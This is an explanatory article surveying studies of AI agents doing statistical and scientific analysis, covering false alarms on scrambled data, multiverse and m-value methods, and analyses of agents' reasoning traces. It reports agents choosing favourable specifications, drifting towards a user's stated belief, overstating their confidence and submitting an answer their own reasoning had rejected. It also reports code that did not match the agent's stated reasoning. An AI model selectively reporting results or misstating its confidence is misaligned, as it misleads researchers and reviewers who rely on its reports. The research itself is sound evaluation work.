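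The other error was running several tests and relying on the most favourable one. On the scrambled data about children's social learning, the agent found no effect of age and no difference between sites in whether children copied others at all. It did find differences between sites in whether they copied the majority, with a smallest p-value of about 0.006, and answered 70. The two models it described had about 16 coefficients between them. If the tests of those coefficients were independent, noise would produce at least one p-value that small about 9% of the time. The question also asked about several effects at once, which gave the agent more ways to reach a partial "yes". The agent's report disclosed the tests that found no effect, so a reader could have discounted the answer.

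Newer models make the second error too. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues took records from real databases and randomly assigned a treatment that had no effect. Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments, with ten rounds to revise the analysis after seeing its result, and then chose which result to report. They found a significant effect in 7.5% of their first analyses and 11.1% of the results they reported, where 5% is expected by chance. The increase was modest, probably because all the analyses of an experiment used the same outcomes and differed only in their adjustments.

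He and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to 6.8% by releasing the data in batches and making the model commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes. When they applied the analyses from those runs to the complete data and picked the most significant result, the rate rose to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model. The analyses themselves were fine, and the false alarms came from choosing among them afterwards.

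### Leading statements and misleading names

The five supposedly harmless changes made the agent's runs less consistent with one another but didn't push the answers towards a particular alternative. Differences between the changes explained less than 6% of the variation in answers on every dataset. In a separate test with a different agent program, the choice of explanatory variable was the most stable step and the final conclusion was the least stable. Most of the instability therefore seems to arise when the agent turns mixed evidence into a verdict.

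Telling an agent what to look for can mislead it more than telling it what the user believes. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of study results with different instructions. When told to look only for weaknesses, the model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under neutral instructions. When told to search for any positive signal in an inconclusive study, it was wrong in all 30 responses. It usually presented the result as credible evidence of no effect rather than claiming a positive one, though the study was too small to show either. Another AI model judged the responses. The tested model ran no analyses of its own, so these findings are only about how it interprets results.

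Column names can also mislead an agent. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) tested a system in which a language model proposes mechanisms to improve predictions of protein production. The system explained 65% of the variation with the true column names, 57% with anonymous names and 49% with swapped names. With swapped names, it also gave biochemical explanations that didn't match the real columns. Knowledge of the field evidently helped when the names were right, so a drop in performance after anonymising them isn't necessarily a fault. A hospital could still test its agent by relabelling the blood marker as an unrelated substance. If the agent gives an equally confident biological explanation for the new name, its explanations add little support to the finding.

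### Asking the agent how sure it is

Asking the agent how stable its conclusion is would take much less computation than running it 200 times. Rewolinski and colleagues tested this approach by having a second agent review each analysis and its code, then estimate how many of 100 reasonable repeats would give a more positive answer. They compared these estimates with the results of the other runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for none, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on scrambled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70 whatever the true figure. A simpler question might get better answers, since this one is unusual and difficult, but studies of simpler questions aren't very encouraging.

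In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked models to review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to find bugs, not just to judge whether the solution was correct, made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so it was no better at telling them apart.

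*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, but suggests that the scores can still help rank tasks. Kaddour and colleagues' results are less encouraging. When the reviewers judged finished solutions in the ordinary way, their AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy on clean material and slightly too high when the evidence was buried. In the repeated CORE-Bench runs, agents were far less confident than their results justified. To correct for these errors, an expert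 would need a record of the same model's stated confidence and actual results on similar analyses, because subtracting a fixed amount can't account for errors that vary in size and direction.

### People and agents on the soccer data

Human analysts' conclusions can be unstable too. In an earlier study, 29 teams of analysts answered the soccer question from the same data. Three data scientists rated the teams' reports on the same scale of 0 to 100, and 76% of the human analyses scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's. With only 29 teams, that gap could easily be due to chance.

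The agent's answers formed two clusters, around 70 and around 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly. Closer agreement among the agent's runs doesn't make them more reliable, because all 100 runs came from one model, while the 29 teams were different people. But skilled analysts also disagreed about this question, so part of the instability comes from the question and the data, and a better model might not remove it. If both people and agents split in this way, it is honest to report that the answer depends on the analysis and to list the choices that change it.

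### Errors that scrambling leaves hidden

An agent can pass both checks and still be wrong. The hospital agent counts dead patients as healthy, which distorts the link between marker and readmission in the same way every time it analyses the real data. Scrambling removes that link, so the agent correctly reports no effect in the scrambled copies. The contrast between real and scrambled data then looks convincing, even though part of it comes from the mistake. The same happens if the marker merely reflects how ill people are.

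Shuffling readmissions from stay to stay would hide the hospital agent's leak. The leak depends on the similarity between one patient's outcomes, and this shuffle removes that similarity along with the real effect. It would be better to leave the readmissions in place and swap whole sets of marker values between patients with the same number of stays. A model that recognises individual patients could then still score well, which would expose the leak. This shuffle also suits the hospital's question of whether the marker adds anything to what doctors already know.

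Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column independently, which also destroys the ordinary links between columns. In hospital data, this could produce a 12-year-old diagnosed with dementia. An agent might say "no" because the table is obviously nonsense, so its false-alarm rate could be higher on realistic data. They suggest that future work use controls that preserve realistic links.

Their evidence comes mainly from one older agent, on datasets it may have seen in training. The low averages on scrambled data suggest it wasn't just repeating published answers, since it could have repeated them there too. But memory may still have influenced which models it chose on the real data. The capuchin result shows it didn't always follow the published conclusion.

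### A cheaper version

Two hundred runs are too many for most laboratories. They would cost about $1,500 for one question, based on the best agent's cost per paper in Kohler and colleagues' rebuilding study. For eight of the 11 datasets, however, 5 to 10 runs on each version led to the same verdict as the full set of runs more than 95% of the time.

A laboratory could therefore run the agent five times on the real data and five times on freshly scrambled copies, using the same neutrally worded instructions each time. An expert would read every scrambled-data run in which the agent answered "yes" to find out how it reached that answer. One more scrambled copy should contain a planted effect large enough to matter, because an agent that always answers "no" would be right every time on the other copies.

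Such a small test can reveal a bad false-alarm problem but can't rule one out. If all five scrambled runs return "no", the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. Twenty runs that all return "no" would lower that limit to about 14%. The small test also can't settle close cases. The school verdict matched the full result less than half the time until there were about 50 runs, and the mortgage verdict needed about 100. With only two or three answers, it is better to look at each one than to apply the Yes check, which always reports a significant result if they are all above 50. When the answers on real data disagree, the laboratory needs more runs or a closer look at the choices that account for the difference.

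An even easier control doesn't require running the agent. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, rebuilt the analyses behind three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology and compared the proposed genes with thousands of random ones. One hypothesis linked five DNA-repair genes to a later response in four cell lines, but 75.6% of random five-gene sets showed a link at least as strong. Four cell lines are too few to refute the idea, but the data don't support it either. A 12-gene signature for prostate cancer ranked patients' risk better than about 98% of random signatures, but 37% of the random signatures showed an effect at least as large.

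The best result was for the gene *CDO1*. Only 0.39% of random genes had a stronger link to the radiation response. This control tests a claim after the agent has chosen it and doesn't account for how many others the agent considered. In a set of 10,000 genes, 0.39% is 39 genes, so a search through all of them would easily find one that looked as good as *CDO1*. Kosmos also used the literature, which may have narrowed its search. Someone would have to run Kosmos itself on scrambled data to find out how often its search produces a result as strong as *CDO1* from noise.

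## Many agents analysing one dataset

Reviewers usually check whether the choices of sample, outcome, controls and model in an analysis are each defensible. An agent's report can pass that check and still mislead, because one dataset may allow hundreds of defensible analyses that disagree. If somebody runs many of them and reports only one, the reader can't tell whether most of the others came out differently. Testing an agent on scrambled data shows what it finds when there is no effect, but not how much its answer on real data depends on its choices.

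### Human teams with the same data

Human analysts disagree in this way too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams answered the question about soccer players' skin colour and red cards. Their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Between them they used 21 different sets of control variables.

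In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

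Researchers dispute how worrying this is. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the soccer project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and questioned the bleak conclusions many people had drawn from it. Analysts may also disagree simply because they estimate different quantities, such as an odds ratio and a risk difference.

### Five ways to frame the same task

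In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) removed that source of disagreement by telling every agent which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets: the soccer data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys, which they used to study TV news and political views. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run and rejected invalid ones, and 67% passed overall.

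Each dataset came with one hypothesis, and the prompts framed it in five ways:

| Framing | Message to the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | No opinion given | 23% |
| Favourable | Assume you are already convinced that it is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, plus "I DONT CARE HOW" | 57% |

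Between the first framing and the last, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Most of the increase came from asking agents to search for support. Telling them the hypothesis was likely to be true or false made only a modest difference.

The audit only narrowed the gap. Even with the strongest framing, 43% of the runs passed an auditor that could read every step. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test. With the neutral framing, it rejected 5% of its own runs and between 19% and 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, but it may also have been lenient towards choices it would have made itself.

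Agents can disagree less when the plan is specific. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team that had analysed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, so the choices the method left open had little effect on the estimate. An expert could run the same test on any published analysis to see how much its methods section leaves undecided.

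### Opposing beliefs and 100 specifications

Agents can also drift towards a preferred answer without being asked to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied this using four disputed questions: immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, they gave one belief to 20 agents and the opposing belief to another 20. Every prompt ended by telling the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

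Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried ten specifications (analysis paths) in each of ten rounds. It then picked one of its 100 specifications as its finding.

The two groups reported systematically different results on all four questions. For immigration, their average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, compared with 2.8 points among 42 human teams. The agent groups' average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7, much more than the 0.6 for the human teams. A smaller gap in the estimates remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures.

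The comparison with human teams needs some caution. Miao and colleagues labelled a human team "anti-immigration" if it had expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, which is a forecast, not a political view. The original study of 73 teams also found that teams' prior beliefs barely predicted their results.

The logs show that the two groups of agents got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as each agent looked at its earlier results and decided what to try next. The gap widened further when the agents chose their final specifications, because they tended to pick ones that suited their beliefs.

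In one case, two agents saw almost identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and decided to adjust for those differences. A competent analyst could defend either response.

Pro-immigration agents also more often measured immigration by the yearly flow of migrants, which tended to give positive estimates, while anti-immigration agents more often used the number already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. When agents select machine-learning experiments by test score, new test data can expose the problem, but no such score shows which measure of immigration is right.

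Bertran and colleagues found that a stated belief made little difference, but in Miao and colleagues' study it was enough to separate the groups. The latter study's design probably explains much of this. It reminded each agent of its perspective at the start of every round and made it produce 100 results before choosing one. The gap between groups remained when the quantity to estimate was fixed in advance, so the agents were not just answering different questions.

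### What reviewers could tell from the reports

GPT-5.4 reviewed the 160 reports and passed 137 (86%), with no significant difference in pass rate between the opposing sides. It looked only for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Another AI agent had already checked the analyses and repaired faulty uncertainty calculations, so the 86% is the pass rate after those corrections.

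People with PhD-level statistical training then reviewed a sample of 40 reports, with three reviewers for each. A majority passed 31 of them (78%), but the reviewers often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, an index on which 1 is perfect agreement. That corresponds to two reviewers giving the same verdict about 60% of the time. On average, a reviewer passed 69% of the reports, and two people who did so at random would agree almost as often:

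$$0.69^2+0.31^2\approx 0.57.$$

A majority of three such random votes would also pass about 77% of reports, close to the actual 78%, so the actual pass rate is weak evidence that those particular reports were sound.

Better reviewers would catch more errors, but even a perfect reviewer could not detect selection here, because the AI and human reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as a published methods section, and nothing about the other 99. Bertran and colleagues' auditor had the transcripts, and its rejection rate for runs ordered to search for support was more than double its rate for the other runs. Those orders were also much more aggressive than a stated belief, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference in detection came from the transcripts.

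### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose measuring where a reported result falls among the acceptable analyses of the same data. Their m-value, short for "multiverse value", is

$$m=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\},$$

where $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random. To calculate it, take the share of analyses with results at least as low as the reported one and the share with results at least as high, then double the smaller share.

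The Agentic Bootstrap procedure estimates these shares by having agents with opposing beliefs, and others with no stated belief, analyse the same data. It logs every specification the agents try and keeps those that pass an AI review.

Suppose the hospital collects 200 acceptable analyses of its blood marker in this way, and its report gives a z-statistic of 2.4. Only four of the 200 analyses reach 2.4 or more. The smaller share is 2%, so the m-value is 0.04. The p-value for the same result is about 0.016, and it measures something else:

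| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The analysis | The data |
| What varies | The sample of patients, assuming the marker has no effect | The choice of acceptable analysis |
| What a small value means | The data would be surprising if there were no effect | Few acceptable analyses give a result this far out |

A report of no link from the hospital would also get a low m-value if nearly every other analysis found one. But a low m-value doesn't prove selection. If analysts chose at random among the acceptable analyses, one in 20 would still get an m-value below 0.05.

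The estimate is also uncertain. With 200 independent analyses, the standard error of the hospital's 0.04 would be about 0.02, but specifications from the same agent run tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

Miao and colleagues applied the method to 897 analyses by the human immigration teams. One analysis reported a strongly negative effect, with a z-statistic of −12.2. Its p-value would be below $10^{-30}$, but its m-value was 0.03. The m-value is twice the smaller share, so about 1.5% of the agents' 4,392 acceptable analyses had a z-statistic of −12.2 or lower. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data supported significant effects in both directions.

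An expert would then want to know what made that analysis so extreme. The cause may be how it calculated the standard error. The data cover about 150,000 respondents, but the immigration figures vary across only about 107 combinations of country and survey year. An analysis that treats the respondents as independent can make its estimate look far more certain than it is.

Of the human analyses, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses and 16.7% among the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but people may also have used good methods that the agents rarely tried. The 897 analyses came from only 42 teams, so they are weaker evidence than 897 independent analyses would be.

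The set of agent analyses cost about $100, and anyone can use it to assess other claims about the same question. That total matches 60 agent runs at $1.68 each, so it appears to exclude the AI review of more than 6,000 specifications. It is still far less than the cost of organising dozens of research teams.

### Which analyses belong in the comparison

The m-value depends on which analyses are in the comparison and how much each counts. The hospital example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 160 of its 200 analyses count patients who died as healthy, and only 40 leave them out. All four results of 2.4 or higher come from those 40. Compared with them alone, the reported result has an m-value of

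$$2\times\frac{4}{40}=0.20,$$

which is unremarkable. The reported analysis looked extreme only because most of the others made the same mistake. Here the unusual analysis is the better one, and a report that made the common mistake could easily have looked typical.

Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set of analyses, and want researchers to fix and publish the protocol that produced it. Their review is meant to remove unsound analyses, and the opposing beliefs to widen the search. These precautions are sensible but don't guarantee that the set is right. The review would remove the hospital's 160 faulty analyses only if the reviewer noticed what had happened to the patients who died.

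To test how much the choice of agent matters, they rebuilt the comparison set with Codex running GPT-5.4. The rankings of the human analyses under the two sets had a correlation of 0.93, and 93% of the analyses got the same result on whether their m-value was below 0.05 and should be flagged. Much of that agreement came from analyses that were not flagged with either set. If each set flagged 13.5% of the analyses, about a quarter of those flagged with one set would not be flagged with the other. The m-value is therefore better for finding analyses that deserve a closer look than for enforcing a strict cut-off.

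The check also left the other settings unchanged, including a prompt that listed seven kinds of choice to vary, so it tests only the effect of changing the agent, not the instructions. Two agents can also overlook the same methods. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

A researcher could generate several sets of AI analyses for comparison and cite the one in which their preferred result looks typical. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that AI-generated collections of analyses could make it easier to pick a desired result from many outcomes. To prevent this, someone other than the researcher could write the prompts and review rules before seeing the result.

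### Testing whether the result drove the choice

Another approach needs no comparison set. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, test whether an agent chose its analysis because the result looked good, which is possible because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the finished analysis code on each. This separates the samples in which the result is at least as significant as the original from those in which it isn't. They then run the agent afresh on samples from both groups and count how often it picks the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

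$$p_{\text{corrected}}=p\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{same analysis}\mid\text{favourable sample})}{\Pr(\text{same analysis})}.$$

For the hospital's p-value of 0.016, suppose the agent picks the reported analysis in 60% of favourable samples but 20% of all samples. Then $\lambda$ is 3 and the corrected p-value is 0.048. If the agent uses the same analysis every time, always leaving out the patients who died, $\lambda$ is 1 and no correction is needed, however unusual that analysis is. But an agent that always counts those patients as healthy also has a $\lambda$ of 1, so this method can't show whether a choice is right.

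When Gunsilius and colleagues tried the method on data about immigration and welfare support, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification.

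The method requires many extra agent runs, and it relies on the agent to describe its own analysis accurately. It also assumes that people wrote the prompt without looking at the data. If a researcher reads the first result and asks the agent to try something else, rerunning the agent doesn't account for the researcher's part in selecting the result.

### Listing the choices once

Running more agents doesn't necessarily uncover more analytical choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one American stock fund. A few choices caused much of the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the volume estimates.

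Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, and the agents changed many of their choices, mostly by imitation. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have read each other's reports is therefore poor evidence that they found the right method.

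The agents also used a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 fitted a linear trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used relative changes. The wording of the task may have encouraged the agents to fit a linear trend, but nothing in their runs showed that another approach existed.

Gao and Xiao therefore developed a method called agentic multiverse analysis, which lists the choice points once instead of waiting for repeated runs to rediscover them:

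1. One agent reads a paper with its data and code, and lists every choice and the possible options.
2. A second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and sets the method for judging significance. It does this before anyone has estimated the alternatives.
3. A third agent runs the combinations of the most important remaining options.
4. A fourth agent checks the code, and serious errors must be fixed before anyone uses the results.

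They applied this to ten published papers, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. Across the papers' main results, the share of specifications that kept both the published direction and statistical significance ranged from 0% to 78%. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition, so a specialist would know to examine how the outcome was defined.

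The list prevents a popular choice from counting many times just because many agents made it. But it gives every combination equal weight, even nearly identical ones, which is arbitrary too. The list can also be incomplete. When a model from another company repeated the work, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On another paper, it omitted a control for pre-treatment trends, and the conclusion survived in 46% of specifications instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

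A conclusion can also be wrong even when many specifications support it. In one of the ten papers, 91 of the 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had begun. The treatment couldn't have caused that earlier effect, so the 91 supporting results were weak evidence for the conclusion.

A low share also doesn't prove that a finding is false. In a companion study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao had agents analyse 324 finance papers with 62,409 specifications. For papers that claimed a directional effect, an average of 68% of specifications kept the claimed direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. A true effect can lose significance when an alternative specification adds noise or measures something slightly different. Gao and Xiao warn against expecting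 a credible result to survive every check, because authors might then report only the checks that pass.

### What to request

Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data. An expert should ask for the whole conversation, including standing instructions and any messages sent after the first results appeared. A remark that the user expects an effect may matter little, but a request to find support for it, or to keep trying, is a reason to distrust a single result.

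The list of every run should include the code, estimate and uncertainty for each specification, because written reports omit many of the decisions made in the analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared reports and code from 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer runs, and found that the reports revealed only about 64% of the decisions in the code. For human teams, the figure was about 53%. In the agents' runs, the decision most strongly associated with the final verdict was how to calculate standard errors, which a reader could easily overlook.

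The report should show where its result falls among all the specifications, for example by plotting the estimates in order and marking the chosen one. Before that comparison, a physician at the hospital should review the specifications with the results hidden and remove any that count patients who died as healthy. If the reported result is still at the edge of the remaining estimates, the agent or the researcher should give a reason for the chosen specification that doesn't depend on its result. Without such a reason, the hospital should use the range of results instead of the single figure.

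## Studies of how agents reason from evidence

A list of every run shows which analyses an agent tried, but not what it concluded from each result or whether a bad result changed its conclusions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, and others to work out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit.

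The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two harnesses. One harness, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning before each action. The other requires only structured tool calls.

### From trace to graph

Ríos-García and colleagues took about 620 of the ReAct traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label them in two passes. In the first, it marked each step with one or more of these labels:

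- **Hypothesis:** a claim that the agent could still revise.
- **Test:** an action that seeks information.
- **Evidence:** anything a tool returns.
- **Judgement:** an interpretation of a result.
- **Commitment:** settling on an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support.

In the second pass, it drew links between the steps, for example from a test to the evidence it produced. A link from a hypothesis to a revised version of it is called an update. The researchers then searched the resulting graphs for patterns such as untested claims, which are hypotheses with no link to a test, and unused evidence, which informs no later step.

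Agents left some evidence unused in 68% of the traces, made an untested claim in 53%, and never updated a belief in 71%. They revised a hypothesis after contradictory evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to examine one hypothesis in only 7%.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms sit in each chemical environment. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation had a six-hydrogen signal where the measured spectrum had a three-hydrogen signal. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester," but submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations are approximate. A chemist would reject that reasoning because an inaccurate simulation can shift a signal's position, but the number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure.

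### What the percentages count

That trace contains a clear error, but the patterns also include harmless behaviour. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that a trace counts if the pattern occurs at least once. Longer traces are therefore more likely to count. If an agent leaves 5% of its tool outputs unused at random, a trace with five outputs has a 23% chance of counting, and one with 30 outputs has a 79% chance. An agent whose first hypothesis was right also counts as never updating a belief, even though it had no reason to update.

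| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Belief never updated | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after contradictory evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Claude had the most unused evidence, but it also had the best scores on most tasks and made the most tool calls. Its higher revision rate is more consistent with its better scores than its unused evidence is. The exact rates are uncertain because the text of the same appendix gives Claude's revision rate as 4%, not 41%.

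Unused evidence was most common in the workflow tasks, at 82% of traces, compared with 60% in the tasks that required hypotheses. Yet agents often succeeded at the workflow tasks. Claude completed every surface-construction task and 73% or 100% of the machine-learning tasks, depending on the harness, but only 22% to 60% of the ion identifications. However, it failed all the hardest microscope workflow tasks.

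The labelling rules probably explain part of the 82%. They count every tool output as evidence, even a message that a file has been saved. They also don't allow a direct link from evidence to the next test or to the final answer. If an agent looks up a crystal structure and passes it directly to the next tool, the graph can show the structure as unused even though the agent used it.

The labeller was also told to leave out any link it was unsure of, which would raise the count further. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with the labels 95.7% of the time. But they seem to have judged only the links the labeller had drawn, so their agreement is little evidence of how many it missed. The labeller was also one of the three models under test.

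The study has no human traces for comparison. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), although critical of agents, notes that people don't spontaneously look for evidence against their own ideas without training. Human chemists would probably show some of these patterns too.

### Does the process matter if the result checks out?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". This is reasonable for the ester, which the agent's own reasoning had ruled out. But an independent check can also justify a result. If a chemist made the proposed compound and its spectrum matched the unknown's in every detail, the identification would be well supported, however badly the agent had reasoned. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports evidence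 that models rely on shortcuts, but it also describes a mathematics project in which Google DeepMind and Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. A mathematician can check such a solution without knowing how the model found it.

An independent check supports only the claim it tests. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), Gogleva, Charman and colleagues gave agents simulated 20-gene networks, each with a hidden fault. The agents could experiment on a network before naming its fault and proposing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but named the right fault in only 55% of them. A treatment can compensate for a fault without correcting it, by changing a gene downstream of the fault. A treatment's success is therefore only weak evidence that the agent's diagnosis is correct.

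A wrong explanation also matters when someone applies the result under new conditions. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents to distinguish simulated muons from electrons using the times at which their light reached a detector. Three agents used the share of light that arrived early in each event's time range. At 10 metres, this share separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed this to electrons producing a sharper first flash, but their own data showed the opposite, with 0.17 of the light arriving in the first nanosecond for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

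At 25 metres, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both particles, so it no longer separated them. A check at 10 metres would have confirmed the result, and a physicist who believed the explanation might then have used the measure at 25 metres. Eulig judged that 7 of 28 runs combined a result that looked right with a wrong explanation, and proposed testing each general claim under changed conditions. The sample is small, but the test is sensible and often easy to run.

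The quality of the reasoning matters most when an independent check is slow or impossible. A laboratory that can test a compound in an afternoon can largely ignore how the agent chose it. If the test would take a year, the agent's reasoning trace can help the laboratory decide whether to run it.

### Newer models and better harnesses

The three models in the April study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models still make similar errors, but some do much better. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had agents measure a material's thermal properties by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. In some tasks, the simulator lacked a physical effect, such as that of a glued joint or a change in conductivity with temperature. For each property, agents had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value.

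At default settings, the ranges that agents reported contained the true value 99% of the time for Claude Fable 5.2, 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 62% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one practice task, the true conductivity was 0.70. Two of Opus's fits, taken together, pointed to 0.71 under gentle heating, but it reported 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Telling agents to widen their ranges didn't help. Opus reached 97% at a higher reasoning setting, so part of the problem was how much it reasoned by default. But more reasoning isn't enough for every model. Qwen3.8 wrote about as much as Opus did at its maximum setting and was right only 38% of the time.

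The agents sometimes gave a correct explanation with a wrong value, or the reverse. When Opus named the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained it 82% of the time even when Astra didn't name the effect, because Astra tended to choose experiments in which the simulator was accurate. An expert who graded only the explanations would have trusted some wrong values.

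Gogleva and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents have trouble working out what each possible fault predicts. In 91% of the sessions where an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, the agent ran at least one such experiment before its diagnosis. Only 30% of those diagnoses were correct. One experiment may not rule out every rival, so the 91% overstates how often agents had enough evidence. The researchers then gave seven models the same experimental records and two possible faults to choose between. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when the records also listed what each fault predicted, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves.

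*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that modern reasoning models, unlike models answering without reasoning, update probabilities correctly in controlled tasks. Those tasks present the evidence clearly, but an agent in a laboratory first has to recognise which results matter.

Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that better harnesses alone can't fix the reasoning. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the models' reasoning ability and 1.5% to the harness. But they tested only two simple harnesses, and the choice between them sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B failed every surface-construction task with ReAct and completed every one with structured tool calls, probably because it often made formatting errors. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent told to plan its work didn't explicitly revise its beliefs,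 but one that had to keep a record of hypotheses, tests and evidence did. Such a record makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't guarantee better conclusions.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The labels in the April study are all based on what the agents wrote. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares relying on such text to a fitness trainer on the phone hearing a client grunt and assuming the client is doing the crunches. According to Science News, research by Kambhampati and others found that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach right answers. An agent's code may also differ from its stated reasoning. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) attributes five of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs, but none of GPT-5.5's, to code that didn't implement what the model had described.

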